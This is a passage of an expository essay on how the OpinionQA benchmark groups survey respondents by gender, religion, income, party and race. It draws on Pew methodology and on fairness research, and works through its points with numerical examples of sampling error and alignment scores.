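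The new question did not drive respondents away either. Although 44% of the English speakers opposed a third option on forms, fewer than 1% skipped the gender question, and no more than 0.5% abandoned the survey at or after that point. About three-quarters of the respondents to each version considered the survey not very biased or not biased at all. Respondents had volunteered for online panels, so the 1.5% is a poor estimate for the country. The comparison between versions is more reliable because respondents were randomly assigned to them.

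Pew adopted the gender question and dropped the one about sex at birth. One of its reasons was that 30% of those who commented on the sex and gender questions disliked having more than one or disliked the word "born". But fewer than 1% of respondents commented on them, so that 30% was at most about 18 people. Pew's better reasons were that most of its research concerns gender and that a question it doesn't need wastes respondents' time.

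The gender question alone can't identify most transgender people. The 1.5% combines people who chose the third answer with people whose gender differed from their sex at birth, and only the first group can be identified once Pew no longer asks about sex at birth. A transgender woman who answers "a woman" is counted as a woman, which is correct for a measure of gender. But a benchmark built on this question would at best have a row for nonbinary people and none for transgender people.

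### Whether the third answer is too rare to report

Pew Research Center says a typical survey has too few people who choose the third answer to its gender question to report their views separately. It does include them in the national figures. In 2022 it estimated that 1% of US adults were nonbinary.

The arithmetic supports Pew for any single question. OpinionQA's poll on guns had 4,168 respondents, and 1% of that is about 42 people. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is

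$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{42}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 points either way. Weighting makes it wider. In Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), a group of 252 people has a margin of 7.5 points, where the simple formula would give 6.2. If weighting had a similar effect on the 42, their margin would be about 18 points. A newspaper could do little with a finding that somewhere between 32% and 68% of nonbinary adults support a policy.

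Recruiting more nonbinary people is difficult too. For the same 2026 survey, Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian adult on its panel so that it could report their views more precisely. Doing this for nonbinary adults would yield only about 100 people from a panel of 10,000.

A benchmark score, however, averages many questions. Chance might make the 42 people look too supportive of one policy and not supportive enough of another, but much of this error would cancel across 1,498 questions. Some would remain because the same 42 people answer every question in a poll, though the average would still be much more stable than any single percentage.

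That leaves the tendency of chance error to lower a small group's score. To estimate the loss on a yes-or-no question, suppose the model's probability of "yes" exactly equals the true share $p$ in the group. The sample will still show a slightly different share $\hat p$, and the average size of the gap is

$$E\,|\hat p - p| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 42 respondents, the average sampling error is about 0.06, so a perfect model would score 0.94 on average. With all 4,168 respondents, it would score 0.99.

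The loss is smaller for models that match a group badly, and it disappears for a model that puts all its probability on one option. The distance is then the average number of steps between that option and each person's answer, and this average is as likely to be too low as too high. Small groups therefore lose points mainly with models that spread their probability over several options.

### The same test for religion

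Hindus, Buddhists and Orthodox Christians each have a row in OpinionQA, and a reasonable guess is that each group made up about 1% of respondents. Each would then have had about as many people in the gun poll as nonbinary adults, who numbered 42, and about the same margin of error.

Some of their scores fit the pattern that chance error would produce:

| Category | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
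| Protestant | 0.820 | 0.694 |
| Atheist | 0.784 | 0.713 |
| Hindu | 0.789 | 0.706 |
| Buddhist | 0.783 | 0.709 |
| Orthodox | 0.781 | 0.692 |

The base model ada scores lower with Hindus, Buddhists and Orthodox Christians than with Protestants. With text-davinci-003, Hindus and Buddhists score higher than Protestants, and Orthodox Christians score almost as high. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically puts more than 99% of its probability on one option, so having a small sample should barely lower a group's score with this model. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because atheists are presumably more numerous than the three small faiths and their scores follow the same pattern, so real differences of opinion must also play a part.

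In OpinionQA, the scores for "Male" and "Female" differ by no more than 0.010 for any of the nine models. The scores for several religion categories differ more, but they are based on far fewer people.

In its own reports, Pew treats the smaller faiths much as it treats nonbinary adults. The inconsistency arises when researchers build a benchmark from the data file. Hindus have a row because the file has a code for "Hindu", while nonbinary people have no row because the polls from before 2020 have no code for them. Anyone who thinks 42 people are too few would have to remove the three religion rows as well to be consistent. It would be better to keep the small rows and print the number of respondents beside each score.

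Pew Research Center's second reason for caution is confidentiality. Nonbinary adults are a small share of the population, and some may not have told the people around them, so Pew takes extra care when it releases data. The codebook has four regions, four age bands and six levels of education, which make 96 combinations, so many of the 42 people would be alone in theirs. Someone who knew that an acquaintance had taken the survey could find that person's record and read the rest of their answers.

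Hindus would be just as easy to find by this method, but their neighbours may well know their religion already, while a nonbinary person's employer may not know their gender. Confidentiality is therefore a stronger reason than sample size for treating the two groups differently. However, it is a reason to withhold the code from the public file, not to leave nonbinary people out of every analysis. Pew could compute a benchmark's averages itself and publish only those.

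### Weighting people who fit neither target

Pollsters weight by sex partly because women tend to answer surveys more readily than men. Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of error, 2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2026) lists 3,082 women and 2,362 men in a sample of 5,511. The other 67 must have chosen a third answer or skipped the question.

The official population shares for raking cover only male and female. Kennedy and colleagues and Martherus (2022), in *Our Approach to Weighting Non-Binary Gender in Survey Research*, compare ways round this. Suppose a sample has 560 women, 430 men and 10 people who chose the third answer, and the official target is 51% female and 49% male. The main options give these weights:

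| Method | Each woman | Each man | Each of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ten | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Assign five to each sex at random | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.90 or 1.13 |
| Count the ten with the women | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| Add a 1% nonbinary share to the target | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The weights for men and women hardly change, so the choice mostly affects how much the ten people count. Kennedy and colleagues object to dropping the ten, because people who gave their time would then have no influence on any result about the population. Dropping them also amounts to assuming that their answers would match the average of everyone else's.

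A statistician can describe assigning a sex to respondents as only predicting how they would have answered the census form, but Kennedy and colleagues argue that nobody can make sure respondents and data users will understand it that way, and that the respondents haven't agreed to it. Counting nonbinary respondents with the women has a sociological rationale, since nonbinary people don't benefit from being seen as men either. But because women are keen to answer surveys, it also lowers nonbinary respondents' weight for a reason unrelated to them.

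Kennedy and colleagues favour different methods for different surveys. They tried two on the Poverty Tracker, a long-running survey of New Yorkers in which 833 people identified as female, 652 as male and 7 as something else. The estimated poverty rate was 23.55% when they added a nonbinary share to the target and 23.65% when they removed the seven people, with a standard error of 1.72 points in both cases. Because the estimates differed so little, the project team chose to add the share on ethical grounds. The team didn't publish a separate figure for the seven, to protect their privacy, but the method would let it combine several panels later.

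Martherus, who works for the polling company Morning Consult, tested five methods of weighting nonbinary respondents by how closely the weighted respondents resembled those in a Census Bureau survey. No method was clearly best. The company chose to use age, education and race to estimate each person's probability of having been born male, largely because this method performed well and was easy to carry out.

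In 2020, Pew Research Center said it would use gender as a stand-in for sex when weighting, because the two match for most people. It was still doing so in August 2026, when it matched its sample to the 2024 American Community Survey on age, education and race, each combined with gender. It didn't explain how it treated people who had chosen the third gender option.

The method affects OpinionQA's sex rows even less than these figures suggest. Because the benchmark rescales the weights within each row, multiplying every woman's weight by 0.90 leaves the "Female" distribution unchanged. Only the combinations of sex with age, education and race can change it, for example by giving young women more weight relative to older ones. The method can affect the national distribution more. If 90% of nonbinary people and 50% of everyone else supported a policy, dropping a 1% nonbinary share would lower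 national support by 0.4 points.

### Federal forms since 2025

In 2022 Martherus hoped the weighting problem might be temporary, because the Biden administration had asked for $10 million to study new questions on sexuality and gender identity for the American Community Survey. In *An Initial Cognitive Evaluation of a 2-step Gender Identity Measure* (2021), federal researchers Miller, Willson and Ryan had already studied a pair of questions for federal surveys, one about sex assigned at birth and one about current gender. The Census Bureau's *ACS Research & Evaluation Analysis Plan (REAP)* (2024) set out a field test of questions on sexual orientation and gender identity.

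In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order recognising only two sexes and barring federal agencies from asking for gender identity on their forms. While the order stands, pollsters are unlikely to get an official estimate of the share of adults who are nonbinary.

The order doesn't bind Pew, which still offers "A man", "A woman" and "In some other way" in the paper questionnaire for its 2026 reference survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a November 2025 panel survey, Pew also marked that year's new recruits for an item labelled TRANSID, which presumably asks whether they are transgender (Pew Research Center, 2026). If so, Pew may eventually be able to identify transgender panelists who answer "a man" or "a woman".

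Pew could also set its own weighting target for the third answer, as it does for religion. The 67 people left over in the 2026 reference survey make up 1.2% of the sample, and some of them may have skipped the question. Sampling error alone would put that share between about 0.9% and 1.5%, so a pollster who used it as a target could easily give nonbinary respondents a quarter too much or too little weight.

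## Income bands and party identification

Pollsters themselves chose the $100,000 income cutoff and the question asking independents which party they lean towards, often for practical reasons such as getting people to answer at all. No federal standard required Pew to use either. Income, party and political ideology together account for 14 of OpinionQA's rows.

### Why surveys ask for a range of incomes

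People refuse to give their income more often than any other demographic detail. Keeter and colleagues report that about 1% or fewer skip Pew's questions on gender, race and education, while 5% skipped the income question in a 2023 survey of its panel. The income refusal rate was higher in Pew's older telephone polls, at about 13%, and is between 20% and 40% in some government surveys.

High earners have long been the most reluctant to report their income. When the Census Bureau first asked about income in 1940, some of them objected, and the Bureau told interviewers to record any amount above $5,000 as "$5,000+". It noted in its instructions that people might report their wages quite willingly once they knew they could keep the exact amount private. OpinionQA's top band, "$100,000 or more", also lets high earners withhold their exact income.

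Other people are willing to answer but don't know the figure. A waiter may have to add up wages, tips and pay from weekend driving, and have only a rough idea of what his wife earns. The Census Bureau asks about each source of income for each person in a household, which takes far more questions than an opinion poll has room for. Pew asks for total family income before taxes in the last calendar year, which people may remember from a tax return. It offers a list of ranges, so someone who forgets a small dividend will usually still pick the right one.

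Pew's income question can be misunderstood because it doesn't spell out that family income should include the earnings of a spouse or live-in partner but not those of a roommate. Two friends who share a flat and earn $60,000 each should both answer $60,000, but one of them might add the two salaries and end up in the top category.

OpinionQA's five income rows correspond to the bands in Pew Research Center's codebook as follows.

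| OpinionQA row | Pew's bands | Pew's three-way recode |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | Under $10,000; $10,000 to $20,000; $20,000 to $30,000 | Under $30,000 |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | $30,000 to $40,000; $40,000 to $50,000 | $30,000 to $74,999 |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | The same | $30,000 to $74,999 |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | The same | $75,000 or more |
| $100,000 or more | $100,000 to $150,000; $150,000 or more | $75,000 or more |

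One income row includes both families living on $9,000 and families living on $29,000, and another includes both families with $105,000 and millionaires. These two rows cover the widest income ranges and are the only income rows in the steering test.

There is an argument for keeping the top income band wide. Keeter and colleagues explain that panel members now typically answer the income question in two steps. The first list runs from "less than $30,000" to "more than $100,000", and only people at either end get a follow-up question. A family with $260,000 might answer the first question but refuse the second, and a benchmark that split the top band at $150,000 would lose such families.

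People who refuse to answer the income question are missing from every income row, though they still count in the national figures. Suppose a tenth of families earning above $100,000 refuse, and support for a tax rise is 20 points lower among them than among the rest. The top row would then overstate support in that income band by two points.

The income bands are crude, but the alignment scores that Santurkar and colleagues report change consistently across them. For seven of the nine models, alignment falls with each higher band. For text-davinci-003 it rises with each higher band, and for text-davinci-002 it rises or stays level. Arbitrary groups would be unlikely to show such consistency, but it is unclear whether income itself causes the pattern. Richer people also tend to have more education, and if poorer respondents' answers are more evenly spread, base models would match them better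 for that reason alone.

### What $70,000 buys

People in the same income band can differ in household size and local cost of living. Keeter and colleagues give the example of one respondent who lives alone in Jackson, Mississippi, on $70,000 a year and another who has the same family income but lives in San Francisco with a spouse and four children. Both belong in OpinionQA's "$50,000 to $75,000" row.

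Pew's remedy is the income tier, which adjusts family income for local prices and household size. It then compares the result, $y$, with the median adjusted income of the whole panel, $M$:

$$\text{lower: } y < \tfrac{2}{3}M \qquad \text{middle: } \tfrac{2}{3}M \le y \le 2M \qquad \text{upper: } y > 2M$$

A common way to adjust for household size is to divide income by the square root of the number of people. Suppose prices are 10% below the national average in Jackson and 20% above it in San Francisco. The two adjusted incomes are then

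$$\frac{70{,}000}{0.9 \times \sqrt{1}} \approx 77{,}800 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{70{,}000}{1.2 \times \sqrt{6}} \approx 23{,}800$$

If the median were $40,000, the lower tier would end at about $26,700 and the upper tier would begin at $80,000. The person in Jackson would be near the top of the middle tier, and the family in San Francisco would be in the lower tier. The price levels and the median are invented, but adjusting for household size alone makes the person's income about two and a half times the family's.

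Adjusting income changed what Pew found about layoffs during the Covid-19 pandemic. When Pew used unadjusted income, people below $30,000 appeared no more likely than people between $30,000 and $74,999 to report that someone in their household had lost a job. When it used adjusted income tiers, people in the lower tier were more likely to report a job loss. Keeter and colleagues say the link between finances and layoffs is generally stronger when Pew measures finances by tier.

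A difference can disappear in this way whenever two bands contain similar mixtures of people. Suppose 50% of families who struggle to pay their bills support some policy, against 30% of comfortable families. If 60% of the lower band and 40% of the higher band are struggling, support is

$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 30 = 42\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 30 = 38\%$$

The 20-point gap between struggling and comfortable families shrinks to four points between the income bands. A model that answers "support" with a probability of 40% scores 0.98 with each band but only 0.90 with either struggling or comfortable families. The table would show a near-perfect match with both bands and hide a moderate error for every family in them.

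It is less certain whether adjusted income tiers would separate people by opinion better than unadjusted bands. Someone's view of a tax on high salaries, for example, might depend more on their salary than on what it buys. Keeter and colleagues report that lower-income adults are the most likely to say that a lack of affordable housing is a major problem where they live, but they don't compare that result with one based on unadjusted income.

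Tiers also have drawbacks. Among Pew's panelists, 30% are in the lower tier, 46% in the middle and 17% in the upper. The other 7% have no tier because they skipped the question about income or the one about household size. The middle tier is also broad, since its upper limit is three times its lower one. Neither tiers nor income bands measure wealth. A retired couple with a small pension and no mortgage could be in the same tier as a couple who spend half their income on rent.

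Santurkar and colleagues probably couldn't have calculated income tiers from the published data. Pew Research Center's codebook doesn't list household size, and the four regions are far too large to show local prices. A benchmark author who wanted tiers would need Pew to calculate and release them.

### What inflation does to a fixed line

OpinionQA's polls run from April 2017 to July 2021, and the top income band starts at $100,000 throughout. Average prices rose by about 10.5% from 2017 to 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, so $100,000 in 2021 bought about as much as $90,500 did in 2017.

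Pew asks about the previous year's income, so its 2017 and 2021 surveys cover income from 2016 and 2020. Prices rose by about 7.8% between those two years. A family that made $93,000 in 2016 and got raises that exactly matched inflation would have made about $100,300 in 2020. It would have moved from the "$75,000 to $100,000" row to the top row without being able to buy anything more. Similarly, a family whose income rose from $29,000 to $31,300 would have left the "Under $30,000" row, so the people in that row were slightly poorer in real terms in 2021 than in 2017.

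Inflation hardly matters for OpinionQA's income bands, because only two of its fifteen polls date from 2021 and the top two bands have nearly the same scores with every model. The problem grows if later researchers keep the same dollar cutoff for comparability, since prices rose by a further 8% in 2022 alone. Income tiers avoid this problem because Pew reassesses each panelist's tier every year against the current median. However, tiers don't show a general fall in income, since no one would change tier if everyone became poorer at the same rate.

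Inflation also affects the steering test. A prompt that gives a family income of "$100,000 or more" doesn't specify a year or household size. A model trained on decades of text may associate that phrase with the comfortable family it described in 1990, but by the time Pew surveyed its respondents, such an income could be fairly modest for a large family in San Francisco.

### Independents and the parties they lean towards

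Pew Research Center measures party identification in two steps. In the codebook's version, Pew first asks panelists whether they consider themselves a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. It then asks anyone who doesn't name one of the two main parties whether "as of today" they "lean more to" the Republican Party or the Democratic Party.

In its own reports, Pew normally uses leaned party, which counts independents who lean Republican as Republicans and those who lean Democratic as Democrats. OpinionQA uses only the first answer people give, before they are asked which party they lean towards. The choice affects how a large share of Americans are classified. Keeter and colleagues say about four in ten don't name either party at first, but in Pew's 2023 reference survey only 8% declined to lean towards one.

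To see how this affects the scores, suppose that out of 100 people, 30 call themselves Republicans, 30 Democrats and 40 independents. Of the independents, 18 lean Republican, 16 lean Democratic and 6 don't lean. The table shows support for a policy in each set, and the alignment of a model that answers "support" with a probability of 51.5%.

| People | Number | Support | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
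| Republicans | 30 | 85% | 0.665 |
| Independents who lean Republican | 18 | 80% | 0.715 |
| Independents who don't lean | 6 | 50% | 0.985 |
| Independents who lean Democratic | 16 | 20% | 0.685 |
| Democrats | 30 | 15% | 0.635 |

Support among all 40 independents is

$$\frac{18 \times 80 + 16 \times 20 + 6 \times 50}{40} = 51.5\%$$

so the model gets a perfect 1.0 for "Independent". It is nevertheless 28.5 points away from those who lean Republican and 31.5 points away from those who lean Democratic.

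Grouping by leaned party would combine the first two rows into a Republican category with 83.1% support and the last two into a Democratic category with 16.7%. The model would score 0.684 with Republicans, 0.652 with Democrats, and 0.985 with the 6 people who don't lean. Readers of the table by first answer would think that the model represented 40% of the public perfectly, while the table by leaned party would show a near-perfect score for 6% and poor scores for everyone else.

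These opinions are invented, but real leaners do resemble partisans. According to Keeter and colleagues, people who lean towards a party support its candidates almost as overwhelmingly as those who name it outright, and they tend to hold similar views on issues. People who refuse to lean are, on average, less interested in politics, know less about it and are far less likely to vote, so neither group fits the popular image of the independent as a swing voter who weighs up each issue.

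Leaned party can still hide differences between leaners and people who name a party straight away, who are older and more politically engaged. The distinction probably matters for questions about the parties themselves, such as whether the country needs a third one, because leaners have declined to call themselves Republicans or Democrats. Under the codebook's instructions, the recode also gives the same residual code to independents who don't lean, supporters of minor parties who don't lean and people who skip both questions.

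The size of that residual category depends on which answers the form offers. Pew's reference survey has no "no lean" option, so people who don't lean have to skip the question. Keeter and colleagues note that pollsters who include such an option find somewhat more people without a preference. Voter registration predicts votes less well than self-reported party does, though it might seem more objective. Many states don't record a party, and some older Southerners who now reliably vote Republican registered as Democrats decades ago and never changed their registration.

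A benchmark author can use both measures. The codebook lists both answers among the variables that Pew usually releases, so anyone with the data could show the five rows of the table above. Sample size is not a major obstacle. OpinionQA's smallest poll has 2,524 respondents, and if 18% of them were independents who leaned Republican, that group would have about 450 people. By contrast, a benchmark author can't recover the Middle Eastern and North African category from Pew's public data.

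The kinds of people who call themselves independents also change over time. *Social Class and Party Identification During the Clinton, Bush, and Obama Presidencies* (Morgan and Lee, 2017) analysed the US General Social Survey from 1994 to 2016 and found that a substantial proportion of eligible working-class voters had turned away from solid identification with either party. The opinions of "independents" could therefore change over such a period because new people joined the group, even if none of the earlier independents changed their minds.

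### Whether party and ideology are demographic traits

OpinionQA lists party and political ideology among its demographic attributes, alongside age and region. Unlike age, a respondent's party can change when she changes her mind about an issue such as immigration.

*The American Voter* (1960), by the political scientists Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, made the classic argument for treating party as more than an opinion. It described party identification as a lasting psychological attachment that people often acquire from their parents and that affects how they judge candidates and issues. On this view, being a Republican is like belonging to the church one grew up in, an attachment that may predict a person's opinions but forms before most of them.

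On the opposite view, people choose a party based on how well each one has governed and how much they agree with it. The party label then summarises opinions they already hold. Keeter and colleagues call party perhaps the most important predictor of people's votes and their opinions on issues, and say the connection has grown stronger. Both theories predict this, so the strength of the connection doesn't show which is right.

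Ideology is closer to a plain opinion. Pew Research Center asks, "In general, would you describe your political views as…" and offers five answers from "Very conservative" to "Very liberal". It reverses the order of the answers for a random half of respondents, a standard precaution with attitude questions. No other profile question currently listed in the codebook has that instruction. Even so, the label is partly an identity. More Americans have long described themselves as conservative than as liberal, though the public as a whole has tended to prefer liberal policies, so some people in the "Conservative" row must disagree with much of what the label suggests.

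If researchers sort people by their opinions and then measure opinions, the rows will differ partly because of the sorting. Suppose half the public supports a policy and a model answers "support" with a probability of 60%. Its alignment with each half of the public depends on how a researcher divides it:

| Halves compared | Support in each half | Alignment with each half |
|---|---|---|
| Odd and even birthdays | 50% and 50% | 0.90 and 0.90 |
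| Liberals and conservatives | 75% and 25% | 0.85 and 0.65 |
| Supporters and opponents of the policy | 100% and 0% | 0.60 and 0.40 |

The model is 10 points from the national figure in every case. Dividing people by birthday shows no bias towards either half, while dividing them by ideology shows a gap of 0.20. The division in the last row is completely circular because it sorts people by the answer that the benchmark is measuring. Ideology falls between birthday and this last division.

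In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003's scores vary more by ideology than by income, while ada's barely do. For text-davinci-003, the highest and lowest scores are 0.060 apart across the five ideology groups and 0.016 apart across the five income groups. For ada, the gaps are 0.031 and 0.026. Grouping people by ideology therefore doesn't guarantee a wide spread in scores. The model's answers also have to lean toward one side, as text-davinci-003's do in matching liberals (0.721) better than very conservative people (0.661).

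Ideology is a good category for finding out which side a model takes. A company that wants its model to treat the main parties evenly also has reason to look at party identification, whatever political scientists decide about its origins. But a low score with "Very conservative" respondents is a different kind of finding from a low score with people over 65. It shows that the model disagrees with people who hold certain views, and a developer might accept that for some views. A model that consistently misjudged people because of their age would be harder to defend.

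### People who change their identities to fit their politics

Egan (2020) proposes in *Identity as Dependent Variable* that some Americans shift identities such as ethnicity, religion and sexuality towards those of the typical member of their own political side, as party and ideology become more important to how they see themselves and the two coalitions come to look more different. A liberal who seldom goes to church, for example, might stop calling himself a Protestant, partly because he thinks of liberals as secular. Egan writes that political scientists generally treat these identities as "unmoved movers", which cause political views and aren't caused by them. Separating party from traits such as religion also assumes that those traits don't depend on politics.

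Egan tested this with a representative panel that recorded the same people's identities and politics over four years. A single poll can show that atheists tend to be liberal, but it can't show which came first. He found that small but statistically significant shares of people changed their ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or class in ways that their earlier party and ideology predicted, bringing their identities into line with their politics. The order of these changes supports his account, but it can't rule out a third cause, such as a move to a city that gave someone both new friends and new ways to describe herself.

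A small share of the public can make up a noticeable part of a small group. Suppose a poll has 400 Protestants, of whom 160 (40%) support a policy, and 40 atheists, of whom 28 (70%) do. Then eight Protestants who support the policy start calling themselves atheists. Only 2% of Protestants have switched, but they make up a sixth of the atheists. Support falls to 38.8% among Protestants (152 of 392) and rises to 75% among atheists (36 of 48). The gap between the two groups has grown from 30 points to about 36, although nobody has changed their mind about the policy.

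Racial identification isn't fixed either. A researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Our Politics Changes Our Racial Views and Identities* says that about 6% of Americans changed their racial identification between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, and that he found 8% doing so from 2016 to 2020. These figures include changes made for any reason, and some people may simply have answered differently on a different day. They are therefore an upper limit on the share of people studied who changed for political reasons, and the true share is probably much lower.

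An experiment by the Survey Center on American Life (2023) gives some reason for caution about Egan's explanation. The center tested whether reminding people of the politics of LGBTQ rights would affect how many identified as LGBTQ, and found no clear effect among about 5,000 respondents. It suggests that the reminder may have been too weak, that respondents may have already known about the political connection, or that the effect may be too small for one survey to detect. It also raises the possibility that friendships matter more, since most LGBTQ Americans have at least some close friends who share their identity. The null result is evidence against the idea that a passing thought about politics changes how people answer, but it is weaker evidence about a change that takes four years.

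*The American Voter* and Egan's study may both be right about different people. *Follow the Party*, a working paper that builds on the 1960 book, uses five rounds of interviews with the same respondents and finds two patterns, which differ in size and in whom they affect. Some long-standing partisans adjust their other identities to resemble the typical member of their party. Other people change party and then change their identities to match. The second group is a bigger problem for a benchmark that pools polls from several years, because its members change category on both party and another identity.

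### Reading party beside age

The choice between these theories affects how a researcher should handle overlapping attributes. A gap between other categories may come from age, and a gap between age groups may come from party. For example, younger people might support a policy more than older people do overall, even though there is no age gap among Democrats or among Republicans.

If people formed their party attachment long before they heard of the policy, the comparison within parties shows that younger and older people differ on the policy because they have different party loyalties, and that age makes no further difference. If people chose their party largely because of policies like this one, the comparison is between people who already agree, so the age gap would disappear even if growing up in a particular period had shaped everyone's views.

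Egan's results extend the problem to religion and ethnicity, on a smaller scale. A researcher who compares Protestants with atheists within each party may underestimate how much religion matters, because religion can influence the choice of party. If the researcher ignores party, they may overestimate it, because some people changed religion to suit their politics. Age and region almost entirely avoid this overestimate, since politics doesn't affect people's age and few people move from the South to the Northeast for political reasons.

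A single results table can't separate these possibilities, but its layout can show that the attributes are not all of the same kind. Party and ideology could go in their own block, labeled as political attributes, with leaners shown separately from other independents. Giving the survey date beside each political row would also help, because a panelist's party, like their race, comes from a profile survey that may be months old.

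## Fairness research on categories that are taken as given

Before OpinionQA existed, researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether software treats some people worse than others, were disputing the view that race and sex are fixed facts about a person. These categories look more fixed than party and ideology, which can change along with a person's opinions. The researchers' work is mostly about software that helps decide who gets bail, a loan or a job, so only some of their criticisms apply to a benchmark of opinions.

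### One code per person

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height. Hanna and colleagues see race as a relation between people that institutions such as censuses, courts and police forces created and still maintain. A data file with one race code per person leaves those institutions out. If borrowers with one code default more often, an analyst who has only the codes may attribute the difference to the borrowers themselves and overlook how banks and employers have treated them.

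Hanna and colleagues' main example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The company behind the program disputed this, and the argument became the best known in the field. Both sides relied on race labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified people. The labels might have come from the defendants themselves, from state records or from an officer's judgment of their appearance. Researchers had spent years comparing error rates for Black and white defendants without knowing who had assigned the race labels.

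Hanna and colleagues also object to fairness criteria that require a statistic, such as the approval rate, to be equal across groups. An analyst can apply such a criterion to any set of groups, so it doesn't account for the particulars of each group's situation.

A developer who wanted a model to get the same score for every benchmark group would face the same objection. Suppose a model differs from White respondents by 0.15 on each of ten questions. It differs from Black respondents by 0.1 on nine of those questions and by 0.6 on the tenth, which is about the police. The average error is 0.15 for both groups, so both score 0.85. The model badly misjudges Black respondents on a question that may matter a great deal to them, even though the scores look fair.

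### Several things called race

Even a carefully recorded race code captures only one of several things people mean by race. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of these dimensions from sociologist Wendy Roth and suggest which research topics each one suits.

| Dimension | How researchers measure it | Topics it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Attitudes, voting, political mobilisation |
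| Racial self-classification | A question with a fixed list of answers | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, residential segregation |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other features | Discrimination, differences in health care |

These can differ for the same person. The Afro-Dominican respondent from the earlier example might describe himself as Dominican and tick "Hispanic" and "Black" on a form, while a police officer might see him only as Black. His opinion of the police may depend more on how officers see him than on which boxes he ticks.

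OpinionQA measures attitudes, for which the table's recommended measure of race is an open question, but OpinionQA's race categories come from a fixed list. The difference probably matters little for most respondents, whose own descriptions of their race usually fit the census categories. Hanna and colleagues also cite a study by Howell and Emerson, who compared five ways of measuring race and found that a five-category measure of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health. This supports using a short list of categories, although the study concerned inequality, not opinion.

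Hanna and colleagues recommend that researchers explain their choice of racial categories, collect more than one measure of race where possible, and test how that choice affects the results. They don't want researchers to stop measuring race, but they do want them to begin with the harms that people from oppressed groups describe, and to ask whether a racial breakdown is the best way to find those harms.

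Rashida Richardson and colleagues examined thirteen US jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This was a serious problem regardless of what a breakdown of the predictions by race might have shown. A similar study of a language model might look at who rated its answers during training and what instructions the raters followed.

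### The dilemma of using racial categories

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe a dilemma for designers of software that affects people's prospects. Software that ignores race will learn from data that reflect racial inequality and will reproduce that inequality. But using racial categories to correct the results reifies the categories, treating a political classification as a natural fact about each person.

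They support the claim that the classification is political with two US Supreme Court cases from a time when the law limited naturalisation largely to white people. In 1922 the court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he wasn't Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, because he wasn't white, although it accepted that he was Caucasian. Civil rights laws later adopted many of the same categories to fight discrimination.

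Benthall and Haynes propose to avoid the dilemma by having software find segregated populations from data such as where people live, their class and their ancestry. A designer could then make the software treat those populations alike without using official racial labels. Hanna and colleagues agree with their account of the problem but doubt the solution. They argue that people still treat one another according to race, so a substitute measure would leave that problem unaddressed. Groups based on housing segregation might also make little sense in a study of courts or schools. People would probably read the new groups as races anyway, as some customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results.

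The dilemma is milder for an opinion benchmark, which doesn't allocate bail or loans. Ignoring race and publishing only a national score could hide a model's poor match with a minority's opinions, but using racial categories could encourage readers to think that each race has its own outlook. The risk is greater when a developer uses the categories to steer or train a model.

Benthall and Haynes also give simpler advice, which is to record who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances. Pew's codebook contains most of this information, so a benchmark author could print it in two lines under the results.

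### Whether sex has an effect of its own

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question whether a researcher can separate a person's sex from the social facts that go with it. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared when researchers looked at each department separately, because women had applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant.

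Two imaginary departments are enough to produce those figures. Suppose one accepts 50% of its applicants and the other 30%, regardless of sex, and that 70% of men but only 25% of women apply to the first. The overall acceptance rates are

$$0.7 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 30 = 44\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25 \times 50 + 0.75 \times 30 = 35\%$$

Researchers often analyse such cases with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission. To estimate the direct effect of sex on admission, the analyst compares men and women who apply to the same department. In the imaginary case, this effect is zero.

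The method assumes modularity, which means that changing one arrow in the causal diagram leaves the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex, because part of being a woman in this society is being expected to prefer some subjects to others. If those expectations disappeared, being a woman would mean something different, and its other effects might change as well.

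They compare sex with being Catholic. It is hard to say what "Catholic" would mean without Sunday Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, so it is also hard to say what someone would be asking if they asked what effect being Catholic has apart from these. Such features are constitutive, meaning they make the category what it is, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule. A cause, by contrast, exists separately from its effect and comes before it.

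Their other example is an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because nothing else in the applicants' lives depends on their earlobes. If schools and parents also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobes would become a social category that the law might need to protect.

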